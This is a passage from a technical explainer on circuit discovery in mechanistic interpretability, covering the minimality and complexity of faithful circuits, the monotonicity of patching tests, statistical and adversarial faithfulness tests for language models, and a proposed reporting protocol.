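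| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | $\{u_1, u_2, u_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks faithfulness | $\{u_2, u_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{u_1\}$ |

Each example fails the next row's requirement. The full network still works without $u_6$. The circuit $\{u_1, u_2, u_3\}$ still works when $u_2$ and $u_3$ are removed together. The circuit $\{u_2, u_4\}$ needs both of its components, but $u_1$ alone does the same job.

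Hadad and colleagues use the first five units as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a better example because it is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, since removing $u_6$ has no effect.

Repeated greedy removal guarantees only a locally minimal circuit, such as the one it returned for the cancelling pair.

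### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Adolfi and colleagues analysed how the time needed to find circuits grows with the size of a ReLU network. A quasi-minimal circuit for one input can be found in polynomial time. Deciding whether a faithful circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete, even for one input, so, like exact verification, it probably has no fast general method. The problem is probably harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

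The proof for one input uses a known hard problem, finding *k* people in a social network who are all friends with each other. The constructed neural network has one unit for each person and one for each friendship. A friendship unit switches on only if the units for both friends are in the circuit. The output switches on only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 friendship units are on, which is the number of friendships among *k* people who are all friends. A small enough faithful circuit therefore exists exactly when such a group does.

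This construction has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't make the problem easy. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of fast approximation, such as a method that always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. They prove similar results for circuits tested with activations from other inputs. Counting the faithful circuits is also hard, so a researcher who has found one usually cannot work out how many others there are.

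These results describe the worst case, and circuits may be easier to find in trained networks, but they make it unlikely that any fast search reliably finds the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the circuits it finds can be useful and still contain many unnecessary components. They don't settle how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

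### When greedy removal is enough

Greedy removal finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks its faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test with this property monotonic. The test with zero patching is not monotonic in the first example, because $\{v_3\}$ outputs *x* but $\{v_1, v_3\}$ outputs 2*x*.

Monotonicity is enough to rule out a smaller faithful circuit inside the one that greedy removal returns. Suppose greedy removal returns *C*, but a smaller circuit *C′* inside *C* is also faithful. Choose a component *c* that is in *C* but not in *C′*. When the loop tested removing *c*, the current circuit contained all of *C*, because the loop never adds components back. Without *c*, that circuit would still have contained all of *C′*, so by monotonicity it would have been faithful, and the loop would have removed *c*. This contradicts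 *c* being in *C*, so no such *C′* exists.

One pass through the components is enough for this guarantee, but monotonicity does not make the smallest circuit easy to find. All the connections in the friendship network are positive, so adding units never switches the output off. This makes the test monotonic, but finding the smallest circuit is still NP-hard.

A fixed replacement value usually gives a test that isn't monotonic. Under zero patching, the success of $\{v_3\}$ shows only that the circuit works while $v_1$ is zero. Adding $v_1$ to the circuit restores its own activation, which that test didn't cover.

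### Why a range of values can restore the guarantee

A range of replacement values solves this problem if it includes whatever the added component will compute. Hadad and colleagues consider the test that requires input robustness and patching robustness at once. They state two conditions under which it is monotonic:

- The patching domain contains the input domain.
- The reachable activations are closed under concatenation, so partial sets of them can be freely recombined.

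The second condition cannot apply across layers, because the activations in the first layer determine those in every later layer. If the first-layer activations from any input could occur together with a later unit's activation from any other input, that unit would have the same activation on both inputs, and so would be constant over the whole domain.

It makes more sense to require free recombination only within each layer. The result then holds for networks in which each layer reads only the layer before it, provided that the test allows replacement values for different layers to come from different inputs. Take one input *z* from the input domain, and suppose that circuit *C* is within the tolerance on *z* for every allowed set of replacement values. Now add a component *c* to the circuit and patch the rest:

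1. In the first layer, the circuit's components compute their activations from *z*, which is also in the patching domain. The other components have activations from some other input in that domain. By recombination, a single input in the patching domain produces this whole mixture.
2. The second layer reads only the first, so the circuit's components there compute what they would compute on that single input. Their activations are reachable too, and can recombine with the replacement values in the second layer.
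3. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the one that contains *c*. Whatever *c* computes is therefore reachable together with the replacement values beside it.
4. Now take *c* out of the circuit again and write in the value it had just computed. Nothing else in the run changes, so the output is the same. This was one of the allowed patches for *C*, so the output is within the tolerance.

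So any output that the larger circuit can give on *z* is one that *C* could already give on *z*. Repeating the argument extends this result to any number of added components. The argument also applies to the patching test on a single reference image, because the image is in its own neighbourhood.

Hadad and colleagues' published proof differs in two steps, neither of which is valid in general. First, it assumes that the circuit's components have the same activations as in a normal run on *z*, but a component that reads from a patched one may compute something else. Second, it pools the outputs from all inputs and compares each with the full network's output on every input. Even the full network can fail this test. In the example with the cancelling pair, the full network outputs 1 when *x* is 1 and 0 when *x* is 0. Comparing its output for *x* = 1 with the reference output for *x* = 0 gives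 an error of 1, although the network has no error on either input.

Arguing layer by layer for one input avoids both problems. In a network with one hidden layer, all the replacement values come from the same layer, so the argument supports the original test. For deeper networks, it supports only the stricter test, which uses separate inputs for separate layers.

### The cancelling pair without recombination

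The units $v_1$ and $v_2$ always have the same activation, so they cannot recombine freely. No input sets one to 1 and the other to 0. Suppose the circuit runs on *x* and the complement takes its activations from *z*, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The outputs are

$$\{v_3\}: \; z - z + x = x \qquad\qquad \{v_1, v_3\}: \; x - z + x = 2x - z$$

The smaller circuit is exact for every *z*, but the larger one is off by the distance between *x* and *z*, which can reach 1. Adding $v_1$ breaks faithfulness, so the range test isn't monotonic here. Greedy removal also gets stuck, because removing any one of the three units causes an error of the same size. Using a verified range instead of zeros or means therefore doesn't by itself prevent the search from keeping unnecessary components.

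A researcher could restore monotonicity by letting each patched unit vary separately over an interval that contains every value it could compute, which interval arithmetic can provide. But $v_1$ could then be 1 while $v_2$ was 0, so $\{v_3\}$ would fail and all three units would be necessary under the new test. Greedy removal would return the same circuit as before, and its guarantee would improve only because the test was stricter.

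### Do real networks meet the condition?

Free recombination requires the components in a layer to vary independently, which is unlikely if they share inputs. Suppose two first-layer neurons take the same pixel as input and both stay active for every image in the domain. If a brighter pixel raises both activations, no image can put one at its maximum and the other at its minimum. If it raises one and lowers the other, no image can put both at their maximum.

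In the MNIST network that Hadad and colleagues trained, all 13 first-layer neurons took all 784 pixels as input. Filters in a convolutional layer are also applied to the same parts of the image. Such networks will almost never meet the condition exactly. Language models are unlikely to meet it either, because the activations within a layer depend strongly on each other.

The condition guarantees that a test is monotonic, but a test can be monotonic without it. In the variant of the earlier three-unit network where $h_1$ and $h_3$ both depend on $x_1$, the two units cannot recombine freely. At a radius of 0.2, every circuit passes, so the test is monotonic anyway. At a radius of 0.4, the empty circuit passes with an error of up to 0.4, but $\{h_3\}$ fails with an error of up to 0.8. Adding $h_3$ breaks faithfulness because its replacement value had been offsetting that of $h_1$.

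We don't know how often this matters in trained networks. The IOI circuit's scores above 100% showed that language models contain components that oppose each other. But opposing effects cause greedy removal to keep an unnecessary group only if they cancel closely enough that the whole group could be removed.

### Finding the smallest circuit from blocking sets

When a test is monotonic, blocking sets make it possible to find the smallest circuit without trying every possible one. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. If a faithful circuit included none, the full network without that set would still contain the whole circuit. By monotonicity, that remaining network would be faithful, so the set would not be a blocking set.

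A hitting set is a set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. Every hitting set is a faithful circuit. If it weren't, the components outside it would form a blocking set that shares no member with it. The smallest hitting set is therefore the smallest faithful circuit.

The original three-unit network meets the recombination condition. At a radius of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.5, removing $h_1$ changes the output by up to 0.4, and removing $h_3$ changes it by up to 0.2. Removing both can change it by 0.6, so they form a blocking set. Removing $h_2$ has no effect. The smallest hitting sets are $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_3\}$, and both are faithful. This proves that $\{h_1\}$, the circuit found by greedy removal, is as small as possible.

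Finding every blocking set would take too long in a larger network. Hadad and colleagues therefore test the removal of single components first, then pairs, then groups of three, and compute the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. If that hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. Otherwise its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because a faithful circuit must include at least one component from each of these blocking sets and possibly from others not yet found. The bound is valid only if the verifier found a failure for each blocking set rather than timing out.

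Without monotonicity, the method can give a wrong answer. For the cancelling pair, removing any single unit breaks faithfulness, so each unit counts as a blocking set. The smallest hitting set therefore contains all three units, and it is faithful because it is the full network. The method would return three units as the minimum, although one is enough.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Hadad and colleagues compared three searches on 50 MNIST images: binary search, greedy removal, and the method based on blocking sets. Each circuit had to work for a single image and pass the combined test for input and patching robustness. The patching domain was slightly larger than the input domain, as the first condition for monotonicity requires.

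With 34 neurons, there are 6,579 groups of one, two or three to test for each image. Hadad and colleagues ran 14 queries in parallel, with a limit of 30 seconds each, so one image could take almost four hours. Binary search was the fastest method but produced the largest circuits. Greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones, and the blocking-set method was the slowest.

No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from its blocking sets. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly as large as the bound, and some of the hitting sets passed the combined test. If the test was monotonic, the greedy circuit was a smallest possible circuit in the runs where its size equaled the bound.

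Hadad and colleagues do not report checking the recombination condition, and the dense first layer makes it unlikely to hold. A circuit smaller than its bound would have proved that the test wasn't monotonic, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the test was monotonic. With the cancelling pair, greedy removal and the blocking-set method also agree on three units, and both are wrong. The certified circuits are still robust, since that guarantee doesn't depend on monotonicity, but it is uncertain whether any of them is the smallest possible.

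Researchers can look for cancelling pairs by trying to remove each pair of components in turn from a finished circuit. This works with any replacement value and doesn't require monotonicity, but it misses larger groups that cancel only together. A circuit of 20 neurons has 190 pairs, and checking them takes up to about two and a half hours with a verifier limited to 45 seconds per query. The IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues rebuilt has 1,041 edges, or about 540,000 pairs, so checking them all would take a great many runs of the model even with zero or mean patching.

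## How can sensitivity to replacement values be tested in large language models?

Researchers can repeat a patching experiment with different prompts and replacement values, and they can search for combinations that make the circuit fail. The proofs described so far cover small vision networks, and current verifiers cannot do the same for a patched language model. The tests available for language models are weaker, and each supports a different claim:

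| Test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Repeat the search on resampled prompts | The circuit does not depend on a few particular prompts |
| Put a confidence interval around the score | The average score is high for the prompts and patches that the researcher sampled from |
| Search for the worst case | The search found no failure, though one may exist |
| Certify the search by random deletion | A small change to the dataset would not reverse most decisions about which components to include |

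Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small and models with about a billion parameters, which are far smaller than current commercial models.

### How much do scores and circuits vary?

Most circuit searches average an edge's effect over many prompts before they decide whether to keep it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this effect varies between prompts. For a prompt *x* and a control prompt *x′*, the effect of edge *e* is

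$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x \mid e = a_e(x')) - Y(x)$$

where *Y* is a performance measure such as the logit difference, and $a_e(x')$ is the signal that the edge carries on the control prompt. They calculated this exactly for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients with edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

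This variation does not by itself make a circuit unstable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. The circuit can still change if many edges have scores close to the cutoff.

To see how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages several gradients. They ran it on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

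| What they changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Drew new datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two 20-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.56 would share about 14 edges. The last row is not fully comparable with the others because it omits the agreement task, whose prompts were not paraphrased. Agreement circuits had an error of about 75% in the instruction-tuned model, so the omission probably lowers the average.

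They also changed the replacement value in the search. In the instruction-tuned model on greater-than, EAP-IG found 28 edges with means and 16 with activations from control prompts. The overlap of 0.571 means that all 16 are among the 28. On agreement, activations from control prompts gave 25 edges, and means gave 24 of those 25. Computing a separate mean for each token position had a larger effect. On greater-than, this gave 33 edges, only 14 of which were among the original 28, and the error rose from 19% to 41%.

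Other choices can matter more than the replacement value. Taking the median of an edge's scores across prompts instead of the sum reduced the overlap with the 28-edge circuit from 0.571 to 0.086, with control-prompt activations used in both cases.

On IOI, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Because these circuits match the full model so poorly, large differences between them are weak evidence that faithful circuits would differ as much.

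In the experiment most like widening a patching domain, Méloux and colleagues created control inputs by adding random noise to the word vectors, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the search selected different edges at different amplitudes, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. The amplitude plays a similar role to the radius, but the experiment tested which circuit a search finds, not whether a given circuit holds up. Random noise is also unlikely to point in the direction that would damage a circuit most.

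### Statistical tests of a given circuit

An earlier set of tests, from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, starts with a finished circuit. Three of them check strict requirements:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score is unrelated to the full model's score.
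- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

Shi and colleagues test minimality by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges, and recording how much the score changes. They repeat this up to 10,000 times. An original edge counts as unnecessary if removing it has no larger effect than removing the added edges, which are presumably irrelevant.

The two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the Python documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

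The equivalence and independence tests reject a circuit only when there is enough evidence that it fails the requirement, so a small dataset makes them easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a defect.

They also compared removing a circuit with removing random sets of edges. When they replaced activations with those from control prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. A plausible explanation is that patching everything from a control prompt just gives the model's normal output on that prompt. If only the circuit is patched, the rest of the network still responds to the original prompt and may push the answer in the wrong direction. Taken alone, the damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of the circuit's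 quality.

As Méloux and colleagues point out, these tests apply to a fixed circuit, so they cannot show whether the search would return the same circuit from a different sample of prompts.

### The dispute over weight-sparse transformers

A recent dispute concerns circuits that look convincing but may not show how the model works. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They pruned these models to isolate the part responsible for each of several simple tasks. These circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with few connections between them.

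Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had claimed. But Drori found several signs that the pruned circuits did not work like the original models:

- For a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
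- In one circuit for the real task, an attention head attended equally to every word. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name.
- Some nodes represented different things before and after pruning. One separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

In another experiment, the model completed sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two people in the prompts used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun from either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low loss. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits almost always predicted the wrong pronoun, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

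The pruning method rewards the correct answer, whether or not the full model would give it. Comparing the circuit's output with the full model's would reveal the nonsense circuit, but it might not reveal the changes in attention or in what a node represents, because different internal computations can produce the same output.

Gao and colleagues set pruned activations to their means over the training data, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that mean patching might have been more faithful, though it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori's results therefore don't show that Gao and colleagues' mean-patched circuits have the same faults. Drori also says the results are evidence against the pruning algorithm, not against training with sparse weights.

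Layer normalisation may be part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the total that reaches the final normalisation step, which then scales up whatever remains, so a weak signal can look like a strong one. Drori prevented this by reusing the scaling factors from the full model, which gave much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller model.

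One commenter on the post praised the evidence but reported that zero patching had generally given larger circuits than mean patching in their experiments. Another argued that, in a large network, a search can get almost any result with very few nodes by patching important components whose effects cancel out, and proposed testing subsets of the complement chosen by an adversary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the pruning problem by removing one weight at a time and checking how well an explanation predicts the effect. It classifies 15% of the nonzero weights as interpretable in one sparse model, 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, and 1.5% in Drori's dense model. These results support the claim that sparse training makes parts of a model easier to explain, but the method doesn't test whether the pruned circuits are faithful.

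### Letting an adversary choose what to patch

An ordinary faithfulness test patches the whole complement at once. In adversarial patching, an optimiser chooses which of those components to patch and leaves the rest running normally. For a circuit *C* with fixed replacement values, the test is

$$\max_{S \subseteq \overline{C}} \; \| f_S(x) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta$$

where $f_S(x)$ is the output with only the components in *S* patched.

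The four-unit example shows why this test is harder to pass. Zeroing all four units does not change the output, because their contributions cancel. But an adversary can choose to zero just the two units with positive weights, which contribute 0.4 each. This lowers the output by 0.8, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.5.

This test is monotonic because the adversary cannot do more damage when a component is added to the circuit, which leaves fewer subsets of the complement to choose from. Greedy removal would therefore return a subset-minimal circuit if the adversary always found the worst subset. For the cancelling pair in the previous section, that circuit would still include all three units, because patching only one member of the pair changes the output. Ordinary patching allows a circuit without either member.

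When many components lie outside the circuit, researchers cannot try patching every subset of them. They can instead patch each component partially, by an amount between 0 and 1, and adjust these amounts by gradient ascent to increase the error. This search may miss the worst subset, so a circuit that passes the test could still fail on a subset the search did not find.

The adversary also needs limits, because it can make a faithful circuit fail the test by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant components each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the output at random on every prompt. Zero patching all of them typically changes the output by about 0.3. An adversary that chooses a new subset for each prompt can patch only the 500 or so positive contributions and change the output by about 5. If it must use one subset for 100 prompts, it can shift the average output by only about 0.4, because each component's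 contributions mostly cancel across prompts.

The reply that proposed adversarial patching recommends restricting the adversary to one subset for a whole batch of prompts. Researchers could also test that subset on new prompts. If the damage largely disappears, the adversary was probably fitting noise.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses adversarial ablation during training instead of as a final test. The method splits a model's weight matrices into many simple parts and is trained to use few of them on any input. An adversary partly or fully removes the supposedly unnecessary parts, and training adjusts the decomposition so that these removals change the output little. The paper applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An earlier version removed parts at random, which is less likely to find damaging combinations.

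Adversarial patching varies which components receive a fixed value, while patching robustness varies the value itself. A circuit can pass either test and fail the other.

### What do probabilistic certificates cover?

*Certified Circuits* gives a guarantee about the search. The method deletes each example in the dataset with probability *p*, runs an existing circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method includes a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of runs, and excludes it if the search omits it in more than a share τ of runs. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

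The number of dataset changes that the certificate covers, *r*, follows from a short argument. Suppose two datasets differ by *r* examples. A run gives the same result on both if it happens to delete all of those examples, which has probability $p^r$. The edits can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above τ stays above one half if

$$p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$$

The image experiments used *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so $p^r$ must be at least 0.55. This holds for one edit but not for two, since 0.6² is 0.36. The guarantee therefore covers adding, deleting or replacing a single image, at a 99.9% confidence level that accounts for the limited number of runs. With larger datasets, the guarantee covered up to 59 edits.

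The paper states that the decision stays the same, but this argument shows only that the majority stays the same. Suppose a search always selects a component unless one unusual image is present. Adding the image lowers the selection rate from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority but is below 95%, so the method would now abstain.

On GPT-2 small, certification reduced the share of edges needed for 100% accuracy from 30% to 13% on IOI and from 4% to 1% on greater-than, but task accuracy is different from faithfulness. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits scored 95% and the full network 78%. Each image circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always favoured that class would also score well. The image tests used only zeros as replacement values, and the certificate does not cover other values.

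Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a guarantee about the average score instead. A researcher first specifies how to sample the prompts and the patches, and then runs the test on *n* independent samples. If scores are between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − γ the sample average differs from the true average by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

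With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. The formula is not valid if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, but Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid in that case. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.095, and a more efficient version adapts to how much the scores vary.

Researchers can also sample suspected failures more often without biasing the estimate, provided they give those results less weight in the average. If they draw at least half of the patches from the original distribution, no result needs a weight above 2.

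Such an interval applies only to the distribution the researcher chose. A circuit could have a high certified average when patched with means and a low one when patched with activations from control prompts. Asiaee's experiments on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small confirm that the choice of patches affects the result. The average can also hide rare failures, and limiting scores to between 0 and 1 hides cases where a circuit does the task more strongly than the full model.

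### A reporting protocol

For a circuit in a language model, a researcher could combine these tests as follows:

1. State what the circuit should explain and set the tolerance before testing. Choose at least two replacement values that suit the question, such as means over control prompts and activations from matched prompts. Add zeros if the circuit should also supply what stays constant across prompts.
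2. Test the same circuit with each value, using the same prompts, output measure and choice of nodes or edges. Include the empty circuit and random circuits of the same size for comparison. For means, state how many prompts went into the average.
3. Report the spread as well as the average for each value: a confidence interval, the 99th percentile of the error, and the share of samples outside the tolerance. If 1,000 independent samples contain no failure, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.
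4. Repeat the search on about 100 resampled datasets. Report the average overlap between the circuits and test each one on prompts that the search did not use. Low overlap with high faithfulness suggests several working circuits, while low overlap with low faithfulness suggests that the search is unreliable.
5. Look for the worst case by trying many pairs of original and control prompts and by letting an adversary choose which components to patch. Report the largest error, the patch that caused it, and how long the search ran. Check any subset that the adversary finds on new prompts.

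The four-unit circuit is simple enough to calculate most of these numbers exactly. The tolerance is 0.5, the four means are equal, and the nearby inputs change each activation by up to 0.02.

| Test | Error | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| All four units set to zero | 0 | Yes |
| All four units set to their means | 0 | Yes |
| Random nearby inputs, average | 0.15 | Yes |
| Random nearby inputs, 99th percentile | 0.45 | Yes |
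| Worst nearby input | 0.64 | No |
| Worst subset set to zero | 0.80 | No |

From the first two rows alone, this circuit would appear perfectly faithful. All six rows would show that it tolerates the two fixed values and at least 99% of nearby inputs, but relies on the complement's effects cancelling out. In a language model, the last two rows would contain only the largest errors found, so the true worst case could be larger.
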